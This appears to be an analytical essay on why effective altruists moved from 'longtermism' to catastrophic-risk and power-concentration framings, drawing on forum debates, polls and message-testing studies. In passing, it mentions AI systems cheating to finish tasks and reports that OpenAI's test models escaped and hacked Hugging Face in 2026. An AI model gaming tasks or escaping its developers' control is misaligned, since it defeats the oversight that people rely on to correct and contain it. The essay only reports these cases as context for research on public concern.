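Tremlett (2025), in *Announcing*, also said he saw the longtermism label far less often on the Effective Altruism Forum, partly for the reasons Alexander had given. In 2026 Rafael Ruiz, commenting on Hutchinson's post, described 80,000 Hours and Forethought as working directly and explicitly on the transition to advanced AI. A career adviser who talks about AI rather than the far future can appeal to people with either motive.

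Barnes guessed that worries about public relations explained almost all of the renaming. Longtermism had become an awkward word. FTX had gone bankrupt a year earlier, and Taipei Times (2023) had reported in August that critics thought a "fringe movement" had too much influence and that Torres called its ideology "really dangerous". Dropping the word could also avoid some objections. In an interview with MacAskill, the economist Tyler Cowen raised several doubts about longtermism. *Why say longtermism and not just extinction risk* argues that none of them would have come up if MacAskill had defended only reducing extinction risk.

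Barnes expected the new labels to bring in more donors and staff, which he thought a longtermist should welcome. But he objected that "global catastrophic risk" hides the difference between a disaster that humanity recovers from and one it doesn't. He also objected that it leaves out work that would improve the future without preventing a catastrophe, such as reforming institutions or saving money for later generations to spend.

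Barnes also worried about how recruits would respond if the arguments changed. Suppose work on these risks is the best use of money only if longtermism is true, and longtermism turns out to be false. An impartial altruist should switch to helping people or animals alive today, but a recruit who had never learned to compare causes probably wouldn't. Barnes also thought it was somewhat deceptive to give people one reason for doing something while acting on another. He found it disorienting that the movement had celebrated MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* and then, with little explanation, practically disowned the word "longtermism".

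### Was it only public relations?

Replying to Barnes, Zabel said that public relations was not her main reason and pointed out that she had drafted her memo in summer 2022. FTX did not collapse until that November, so she wasn't reacting to the scandal, though she could already have been worried about longtermism's reputation. She added that her preference for "GCR" had grown much stronger as she came to expect powerful AI sooner.

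Michael Townsend, a researcher at Giving What We Can, also denied that his organisation had acted for public relations reasons. He said it had renamed one of its cause areas from "creating a better future" to "reducing global catastrophic risks" so that the name would suit both donors who want to safeguard future generations and those who think reducing these risks is the best way to help people alive today. The organisation would still recommend projects that made sense only to a longtermist. He said it had stopped managing communications for the Longtermism Fund because it wanted to judge Longview's grants more independently.

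Townsend still found longtermism very compelling when his organisation changed the name of the cause, and he was disappointed to see people moving away from it. Someone who knew only about the name change might wrongly conclude that the staff had lost interest in the far future.

Another commenter, Vanessa, objected to the phrase "PR concerns" because it suggests that everyone doing the actual work is a longtermist. She works on technical AI safety and is not a longtermist, so the new label describes her reasons better than the old one did. She added that even people who care mostly about one group have a reason to prevent global catastrophes, since something that kills almost everyone will kill most of that group too.

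It also isn't clear that the new names are good public relations. Moss said he knew of no research testing whether they appeal to people more than "longtermism" does.

A commenter called Arepo doubted that there had been a real shift, because some of the movement's central organisations still seemed to favour longtermist projects. Arepo also thought the earlier message had been the more dishonest one, because Nanda and Alexander told people that an existential catastrophe might kill them, although many longtermists take seriously only catastrophes that leave almost nobody alive.

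### From extinction to concentrated power

Hutchinson described the second shift in May 2026. She recalled that in the mid-2010s, people who cared about the universe trillions of years from now mostly tried to prevent events that would kill everyone. She said they now worked more often on dangers they didn't expect to cause extinction, especially extreme concentration of power. She explained in a comment that she meant people who had called themselves effective altruists and longtermists for years but had changed what they worked on.

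She gave three possible reasons, all changes in the world. The first is that alignment looks more promising than some people expected. Ten years ago it seemed possible that an AI would not understand human goals at all. Today's systems can often work out what someone wants from a short, vague request, and when they misbehave, their aims are often easy to understand, as when they cheat to finish a task. More people also work on alignment now, so one more person may make less difference.

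AI has also improved steadily and fairly quickly, which may give a few ambitious people time to see what superintelligence could do for them before governments have time to stop them. If AI had gone from useless to superintelligent in days, nobody would have had time to plan how to control it, and if it were improving very slowly, governments could adapt. Finally, Hutchinson thought American government was in a worse state than people might have expected at this point, with a federal government unusually opposed to AI safety laws and less respectful of the separation of powers.

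None of these reasons requires longtermists to have changed what they value. Someone who wants to protect a vast future will pay more attention to dictators if AI takeover becomes less likely and dictatorship more likely. A doctor who only wants her patients to live has less reason to shift her attention to dictators. So Hutchinson's longtermists seem to have kept the future-potential motive and changed their minds about the danger.

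But Hutchinson also suspected that some of the causes were social. The upheaval on OpenAI's board had made power-seeking by people in the industry more vivid, and political division had made protecting American democracy feel more urgent. AI safety had also gained many allies who don't care about the very distant future and find tyranny easier to believe in than extinction. That gave longtermists a perhaps unconscious reason to talk about tyranny. Hutchinson had become more inclined to prioritise such risks herself, and was nervous that she was partly deferring to the "general zeitgeist".

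New arguments for improving the future don't fully explain the timing. When a commenter suggested this explanation, Hutchinson replied that people had been making such arguments since the late 2010s. The arguments might have reached more people recently, but anyone who already knew them should have changed less.

The shift may also be shorter than she remembered. Tobias Häberli agreed that it had happened over the past two years but thought effective altruists had been unusually focused on extinction just before that. He remembered more discussion of positive visions of the future a decade ago. If so, some longtermists have returned to an earlier interest.

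### The summit poll

MacAskill replied to Hutchinson with a poll from the Existential Security Summit in February 2026. He asked people to rank nine areas by priority, imagining that they could assign one highly capable person to any area. Sixteen people answered.

| Combined rank | Area |
|---|---|
| 1 | AI-enabled concentration of human power |
| 2 | Misaligned AI that seeks power |
| 3 (tie) | AI's effects on knowledge, coordination and decision-making |
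| 3 (tie) | Governance after AGI |
| 5 | Biological risks |
| 6 | The character of AI systems |
| 7 | The wellbeing and rights of AI systems |
| 8 | Acausal trade (cooperation between agents that can't affect each other) |
| 9 | Space governance |

MacAskill presented this as some evidence for the shift, but warned that the sample was tiny and that people had chosen whether to respond. There is also no earlier poll to compare it with, so it can't show that anyone's priorities changed.

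The question was about where one more person would do the most good, not which danger is worst. MacAskill estimated that effective altruists and the AI safety community put perhaps 10 to 100 times as much money and labour into AI safety as into preventing extreme concentration of power, even after adjusting for quality. A respondent could therefore think AI takeover was a much greater threat and still assign the next person to work on preventing concentration of power. MacAskill thought the shift partly corrected this imbalance.

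The respondents also were not simply favouring whatever matters most in the distant future, since they ranked space governance last, which has little to do with anyone's safety in the next few decades. Concentrated power could harm people alive today as well as their descendants, so someone with either motive could have ranked it first.

### Existential Choices Debate Week

A year earlier, from 17 to 23 March 2025, users of the Effective Altruism Forum debated much the same choice. They voted by marking on a scale how strongly they agreed or disagreed that one more person or funder would do more good by "reducing the chance of our extinction" than by improving the futures in which we survive.

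The votes are hard to interpret because "our" meant all intelligent life originating on Earth, including digital minds. MacAskill warned in a post collected under *Existential Choices Debate Week* that this would confuse people. If an AI killed every human and then built a civilisation, intelligent life from Earth would survive. Most work on AI alignment would therefore count as improving the future, and someone whose top priority was stopping AI from killing everyone could vote against preventing "extinction".

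The comments that Tremlett (2025) collected in *Discussion Thread* alongside the votes show that he was right to worry. Owen Cotton-Barratt thought that existential risk from AI deserved the most attention, and so disagreed with the statement. Another user thought he had moved the slider the wrong way. William Kiely thought that the definition completely changed the statement's ordinary meaning, so he ignored it and voted "fairly strongly agree". During the week, Tremlett proposed that a takeover by an AI without moral value should count as extinction after all. Two people with the same priorities could have voted on opposite sides, so even an exact count would not show how many people wanted to put human survival first.

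Many of those who favoured preventing extinction said it was easier to do something about. Buck thought that improving good futures was probably more important but much less tractable. Tremlett agreed about tractability and was also uncomfortable with shaping the future in detail, because he would probably dislike many of the visions of the future that people found unobjectionable a century ago. Both views are compatible with caring a great deal about the distant future.

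On the other side, Derek Shiller pointed out that people in general have reason to worry about extinction, but few are thinking about how to reach a worthwhile future. Michael St Jules rejected one of the main arguments for a vast future, that it is valuable to bring future beings into existence for their own sake. He still gave the beings who might exist if humanity survives priority over the billions an extinction would kill, because there might be an enormous number of them and their lives could go well or badly.

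Hardly anyone gave their own or their family's survival as a reason. The organisers had asked where the next talented person or funder would do the most good, and people usually leave out their own interests when answering a question like that, so many of them may still have been afraid.

### Changed minds and new arrivals

Some people did change their minds, as Hutchinson thought. During the debate week, over a year before her post, Matrice Jacobine wrote that recent progress in language models had made easy alignment and difficult governance seem more likely. Another user, Sharmake, now leaned towards improving the future, partly because work on alignment seemed likely to be less neglected. Sharmake also no longer assumed that humanity would achieve most of what it could if it survived. Ben Millwood commented on Hutchinson's post that he had first worried about extinction and had added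 other dangers as he thought through how each might happen.

These are changes of belief, though, and there is much less evidence that people's values changed. In the EA Survey, average agreement that the long-term future matters most barely fell between 2022 and 2024. Those surveys included different people, most of whom did not work on existential risk, but a widespread loss of interest in the far future should have produced a larger fall.

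Events since Hutchinson's post may help to distinguish between the two kinds of reason she described. If longtermists turned to power concentration because alignment looked easier, some of them should return to alignment after incidents like the escape of OpenAI's test models in July 2026. They might keep working on power concentration if they were mostly following their friends and allies.

New arrivals could change the balance without anyone changing their mind. Suppose 1,000 people worked in the field in 2022 and 60% of them were mainly moved by the value of a vast future. If another 1,000 people joined and only 30% of them had the same main motive, the share in the whole field would fall to 45%.

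Tristan Katz suggested something like this in reply to Hutchinson. He wrote that many of those who talked about AI safety when it was "young and, er, weird" were longtermists, but that it has since become an ordinary concern that people can share without agreeing about the future. Vanessa is one example, and Zabel's remark that recruits drawn in by existential risk alone had become less rare by 2023 is consistent with this. This is the best explanation for a change in motives across the field, but it can't explain the shift Hutchinson meant, because she was talking about people who had been longtermists for years.

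### Changed frames and dropped labels

The renamed funds and teams are the clearest case of a change in framing. Townsend describes an organisation choosing a name that suits more donors while remaining open to the same kinds of project. Reputation probably had something to do with the wider change, but organisations also had an honest reason for it, because they wanted to include people like Vanessa.

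A commenter called jackva thought that public appeal could entirely explain Hutchinson's shift too, because many more people can understand the danger of concentrated power than the danger of extinction. The debate week is evidence against this, because longtermists who only wanted to sound reasonable to outsiders probably wouldn't have spent a week arguing in public about whether preventing extinction was the best use of the next person's time. In fact, jackva criticised the event in *jackva's quick takes* because it would make effective altruists look out of touch with more than 95% of people trying to do good and would alienate potential allies.

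Jordan Arel offered a more speculative explanation. When organisations began to talk about existential risk instead of longtermism, the people who cared most about extinction may have stopped calling themselves longtermists, because the word had become a liability. Those who cared about the quality of the future had more reason to keep it. Suppose that of 100 self-described longtermists, 60 work on extinction and 40 on the quality of the future. If 30 of the 60 drop the label but keep their jobs, the share of self-described longtermists who work on extinction falls from 60% to 43%.

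Arel's explanation depends on people having dropped the label "longtermist", and impressions differ on whether they have. Arepo rarely meets anyone who still identifies as a longtermist. Hutchinson said her experience was quite different, and that she finds "longtermist" a more natural description of herself than "effective altruist". She also believes that particular people have changed what they work on, which a change of label can't explain. But she didn't say how many, so some of what she noticed could still be the effect Arel described.

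### Data that would separate the explanations

To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to survey the same people every few years, including those who leave the movement or stop using its labels. The survey would need to cover what each person works on, how likely they think extinction is, and how they would choose when the two motives conflict, such as in Parfit's three outcomes.

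| What happened | What researchers would find |
|---|---|
| People changed their beliefs | The same people give different odds of extinction or dictatorship, but judge Parfit's outcomes as before |
| People changed their values | The same people judge Parfit's outcomes differently |
| New people arrived | Long-standing workers answer as before, and those who joined after 2022 answer differently |
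| Only the public frame changed | Organisations describe their work differently, but their grants and their staff's anonymous answers stay the same |
| People dropped the label | As many people as before work on extinction, but fewer of them call themselves longtermists |

More than one of these could be true. Researchers can't question people in 2022, but old grant decisions would still help. If the Emerging Challenges Fund turned down projects that it would have supported as the Longtermism Fund, more than its name changed.

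Rethink Priorities could use its next EA Survey to ask people who work on these risks when they started and how they would choose in such cases. One survey would be enough to compare newcomers with people who joined before 2022. But the newcomers might come to think like their colleagues after a few years in the field, so the researchers would need to ask them again.

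## Which motive persuades people outside the field?

When several organisations dropped the word "longtermism" in 2023, Moss knew of no research on whether the public preferred the new names. There is now some research, and it finds that most people outside the field think first of those who would die in a catastrophe and prefer "global catastrophic risk reduction" to "longtermism". But when campaigners tested messages about AI, those about extinction did worse than those about jobs and children. Nobody seems to have tested which message leads people to work on these risks, and it may not be the one most people like.

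### Parfit's question, put to the public

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), Schubert, Caviola and Faber studied how about 2,500 people in Britain and the United States think about human extinction. Most participants answered an adapted version of Parfit's comparison. The researchers replaced "peace" with "no catastrophe" because peace sounds good in itself, and they didn't say what the catastrophe was. They also lowered the death toll of the middle outcome from 99% to 80% to make recovery more plausible.

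Participants ranked the three outcomes. Those who put no catastrophe first and extinction last then said whether the difference between nobody dying and 80% dying was greater than the difference between 80% dying and everyone dying. The first difference involves four times as many deaths as the second, so a person who counts only deaths should call it greater. The researchers describe anyone who gives the other answer as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

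Only 23% of the British participants and 19% of the Americans found extinction uniquely bad, much as Parfit had expected. Other participants answered one of four altered versions:

- the catastrophe struck zebras instead of humans;
- it left people unable to have children instead of killing them;
- a short reminder asked people to consider the long-term consequences, and explained that humanity could recover from losing 80% of its members but would have no future if it went extinct;
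- humanity would enjoy a very long future without war, crime or depression, unless it died out.

The table shows the share who found extinction uniquely bad.

| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students | People who put existential risk first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic question | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | not asked | not asked |
| No more children | 47% | 29% | not asked | not asked |
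| Reminder about the long term | 50% | 39% | not asked | not asked |
| Very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

These percentages leave out people who ranked the outcomes in a different order, including 17% of the British participants who were asked the basic question and a third of the Oxford students.

Schubert and colleagues conclude that people feel strongly for the victims and so concentrate on the immediate deaths. The zebra version supports this, since people probably feel less for zebras. The version about having children gives clear support only in Britain, because the difference in America could be due to chance.

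Most people, then, don't think of the value of a long future unprompted. A few sentences giving a short form of the argument about the future roughly doubled the share who found extinction uniquely bad. But half of the British participants and 61% of the Americans who read them still thought that the first 80% of deaths made the greater difference.

The version with the very good future had the largest effect, but it changed several things at once. Respondents were told that humanity would recover from losing 80% of its members, whereas someone answering the basic question might have assumed that civilisation would never recover from more than six billion deaths. They were also told that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture. Someone like Adams, who sees humanity as a continuing project, could find that loss terrible without caring how many happy people might live later.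 So the 77% includes people who had different reasons for their answer.

In a separate survey of 183 Americans, the average participant expected the future to be about as good as the present, and was close to neutral on whether adding a happy person makes the world better. Those who expected a better future tended to think extinction was worse. A recruiter who appeals to humanity's potential therefore has to convince most listeners that the future will be good as well as long.

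### People who already put existential risk first

The last column of the table comes from 71 people whom the researchers found through an effective altruism newsletter and social media groups about existential risk, and who all named reducing existential risk as their most important cause. Of the 28 who answered the basic question and ranked the outcomes as expected, 24 found extinction uniquely bad. Telling others in this group that the future would be very good made no significant difference.

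Schubert and colleagues suggest that this judgement "may be a key motivator" for people who devote themselves to preventing extinction. The difference from the public is striking, and it suggests that few of these people were counting only deaths. But many of them had probably met Parfit's argument in effective altruism, so they may have learned the judgement after becoming interested in the risks. Their answer also fits both a wish to protect a vast future and a wish for humanity not to end. Like the EA Survey, the study probably missed many people who work on these risks outside effective altruism.

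The public may share the wish to prevent extinction. In *Preferences for the long-term continuation of humanity*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues report that people preferred a long human future with few people alive at a time, such as a million people for 300,000 years, to a shorter one. The researchers take this as a sign that people value humanity's continued existence for reasons beyond the welfare of those who would live.

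### A priority, but not the first

People can think extinction would be terrible and still want the government to spend its money on something else. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked 185 Americans whether reducing the risk of extinction should be the very highest priority of governments and society, and 63% agreed. But when 251 other Americans ranked it against seven other issues, it came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of only transport and car crashes.

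The average rank doesn't show how much people disagreed about where to place extinction. The ranks they gave it varied more than random ranks would have, so many people must have put it near the top or near the bottom.

Coleman and colleagues also gave people a list of reasons why extinction might be bad. People most strongly endorsed the loss of all human progress, the duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who would die. So people do accept reasons based on the future when shown them, even if few think of them when answering Parfit's question. Most don't seem to see concern for the living and concern for later generations as conflicting.

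The median American in the first group thought there was a 5% chance of extinction this century, but that the chance would have to be 30% for extinction to be the top priority. The researchers tried two ways of changing people's priorities:

1. They asked people how likely the death of everyone in a city of one million would have to be for preventing it to be the top priority, and then asked the same question about all of humanity. The comparison lowered the median answer for humanity from 20% to 9.5%, but people gave extinction no more priority over healthcare, education and other issues than before.
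2. They spent 10 to 15 minutes teaching people to multiply the probability of an event by the size of its consequences. This didn't change people's priorities either. It did lower their median estimate of the chance of extinction, from 12% to 5%.

The second result is discouraging for anyone who hopes to persuade the public with the usual argument from small probabilities and enormous stakes. But the researchers didn't closely examine how much more people care about those already alive, so we can't tell whether that preference explains why healthcare came first.

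A recent American poll found a similar gap between belief and priority. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% of 3,008 registered voters thought AI would probably cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. "Don't care" is too strong, since a voter could care a great deal about her third most important issue. Still, most of the voters who expected extinction did not put AI in their top two.

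Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* examines objections to a 2023 statement that preventing extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In an earlier poll, 59% of Americans agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. The most common objection was that other priorities mattered more, and 23% of the objectors rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction.

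### Is "longtermism" unpopular?

In 2022, MacAskill thought that longtermism might appeal to the public slightly more than existential risk did. In his reply to Alexander under *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”*, he relied partly on message tests by Rethink Priorities. He said that the educated public had reacted about equally well to both ideas, and quoted the three messages that did best:

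- COVID-19 shows that we must prepare for pandemics and other risks to humanity's long-term future;
- the chance that your children or grandchildren will face a serious threat is uncomfortably high;
- we should ensure a good future for our grandchildren and the generations that follow them.

A commenter objected that the first two messages are mainly about risk, and suspected that the words "ensure a good future" also explained much of the third one's appeal. This seems right. None of the messages mentions millions of years or trillions of people, and two are about the listener's own descendants, so a person could like all three because she loves her grandchildren. MacAskill also reported that "global catastrophic risk" and "long-term risk" had done a fair amount better than "existential risk" as names for the danger, and that the tests included no message specifically about AI.

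Rethink Priorities published a more direct comparison, *Testing Framings of EA and Longtermism*, in November 2024. The researchers ran three pilot studies and weighted the answers to match the adult population. Open Philanthropy's *Rethink Priorities Effective Altruism Brand Strategy Research* lists a grant of $88,240 for experiments of this kind.

| Sample | What people rated | Main result |
|---|---|---|
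| About 1,400 Americans | Causes, each in a moderate or a more controversial wording | People generally liked the controversial wording less, but not for pandemics or climate change |
| About 2,100 Americans | Names of ideas, descriptions of them, or both | Longtermism did badly in all three forms |
| About 1,200 Britons | Names with descriptions | AI safety, pandemic preparedness and global catastrophic risk reduction did best, and longtermism did worst |

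The British participants rated AI safety 6.00 on average, global catastrophic risk reduction 5.95, and longtermism 4.75, on a scale from 1 to 7 where 4 was neutral. So they didn't dislike longtermism overall, but they liked it much less than the alternatives. Rethink Priorities estimated that about 78% of people would rate AI safety higher than longtermism. Global catastrophic risk reduction came first and longtermism last when people said which topic they would most like to learn more about.

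The pandemic result is encouraging for people who want to talk openly about extinction. Americans liked pandemic preparedness about as much when the description included a warning that a pandemic "could threaten the destruction of humanity" as when it covered only strengthening health systems. The researchers suggest that COVID-19 may have made such warnings sound less alarmist.

But these studies don't show that people prefer one motive to the other. The description of global catastrophic risk reduction lists pandemics, nuclear war and asteroids, without specifying whether the aim is to protect people alive today or later generations. The description of longtermism mentions no danger, only a duty to influence a future "potentially hundreds or thousands of years away". Someone who cares about the far future might still find a list of disasters more persuasive than an abstract duty. A fairer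 test would describe one project, such as a vaccine programme, and vary only the reason given for supporting it.

Rethink Priorities also warned against relying much on the results until larger studies with other wordings had replicated them. The results may still be better than guesswork. Before publishing, the researchers asked users of Manifold, a website where people bet on predictions, to forecast six of the comparisons, and the users got four wrong. They correctly expected "existential risk reduction" to beat "longtermism", but wrongly expected effective altruism to beat global catastrophic risk reduction.

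### Messages about extinction from AI

Alexander wanted to start by telling people that they might die soon, but few people think of AI when they think of extinction. In the summer of 2024, Rethink Priorities asked about 1,450 British adults to list the three things most likely to wipe out humanity within 100 years, without suggesting any answers. It estimated that 58% of the public would mention climate change, 42% nuclear or similar weapons, 37% pandemics and only 9% AI. Someone who warns about dying from AI therefore has to convince most people that the danger exists before they will care how large it is.

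The warning may also put people off. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that existential risk had the least potential to mobilise them in every demographic group. Jobs and children had the most. The researchers think people avoid reminders of their own death and find it hard to relate to a disaster nobody has experienced. If they are right about death, the most personal version of the extinction-prevention message has a serious weakness, because it depends on people thinking about their own death.

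Trippenbach and colleagues recognise that this will surprise people in AI safety, who they write "were all moved to action by the early warnings of mortal danger". This claim is too sweeping and they offer no data for it, but it does show that campaigners with ties to the field think fear of death brought its members in. They suggest that these people are unusual because they can face such warnings and still work effectively.

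They want to increase public demand for regulation. A campaign about job losses might do that without attracting anyone who wants to spend years studying how to control AI systems.

People may take warnings more seriously after hearing about a real incident. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups in July and August 2026, in which American conservatives and liberals rated messages as they listened. In the first round, the consultancy cited warnings from Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In the second round, it described how OpenAI's test models had escaped and hacked another company, Hugging Face, that summer. Most participants hadn't heard about it, many were horrified, and catastrophic risks no longer seemed implausible to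 them.

The second script also included an admission that the danger sounds like science fiction, and it replaced a weak argument about AI making people dumber, so the incident may not explain all of the difference. Engagious gives no figures, and focus groups are too small to represent the public. Still, the change makes sense, because people who already want to live need a reason to believe the warning, not a new moral argument. Participants in the first round supported the proposed safety policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe, which is another reason not to infer people's motives from the policies they support.

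Longer events can also raise people's estimates of the danger. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed people at a Harvard talk based on Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The 89 people who answered both before and after the talk raised their average estimate of the chance that AI would kill or permanently disempower humanity from about 50% to 57%. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them.

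Soares gave the talk himself, and his audience was already unusually worried. Before the talk, 93% agreed that preventing extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. Kestin and Soares had no comparison group and didn't ask people what they planned to do. *Effective AI Outreach* concludes that brief, targeted teaching can make people more aware of and concerned about catastrophic risks from AI, but a person can become more concerned without deciding to work on the problem.

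None of these tests compared a message about dying from AI with one about losing a vast future to AI. They show that some people become more worried when they hear about the danger, but not which of the two reasons persuades them more.

### From approval to a career

Rating an idea 6 out of 7 takes much less commitment than changing career, which can mean moving to another city, taking a pay cut or starting a new degree. None of the experiments described here tracked whether people who saw a message later took a job in the field. In later studies, Rethink Priorities planned to measure interest in joining a movement or a mailing list, which would be closer to action but still far less of a commitment than a new career.

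People in the field base their claims about recruitment mostly on their own conversations, and this includes Zabel's remarks about who had joined and why. A commenter on *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"* who often talks with newcomers to effective altruism found it easier to get them to take longtermism seriously than the idea that AI might kill them personally. Another commenter, a psychology professor, suspected that many people would respond better to hopeful visions of the future than to alarm. Newcomers to effective altruism have already shown an interest in unusual moral ideas, so their reactions may be poor evidence of how people who have never heard of it would respond.

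The most popular message might not recruit the most people. Suppose a university sends 10,000 students a message about pandemics that might kill them, and another 10,000 a message about future generations who might never be born because of a pandemic. The first message could please 7,000 students and persuade five to apply for a biosecurity course, while the second pleases only 3,000 and persuades 15. The opposite could just as easily happen, and a survey of which message students like wouldn't show which one leads more of them to apply.

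Longtermism could be unpopular and still be a good way to find recruits, because the field needs only a tiny fraction of the population to work in it, while a campaign for a new law needs the support of millions. The 23% of British participants who found extinction uniquely bad without any prompting would be a small minority in an election, but that share of the population is far more people than the field could ever employ.

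Researchers could test this by randomly showing people one of two advertisements for the same course and counting how many apply. If 1 viewer in 1,000 applied after seeing one advertisement and 1.5 in 1,000 after seeing the other, each advertisement would need about 80,000 viewers to detect the difference reliably. That is feasible online. Comparing how many applicants were still working on the problem five years later would be much harder, because there would be so few of them.
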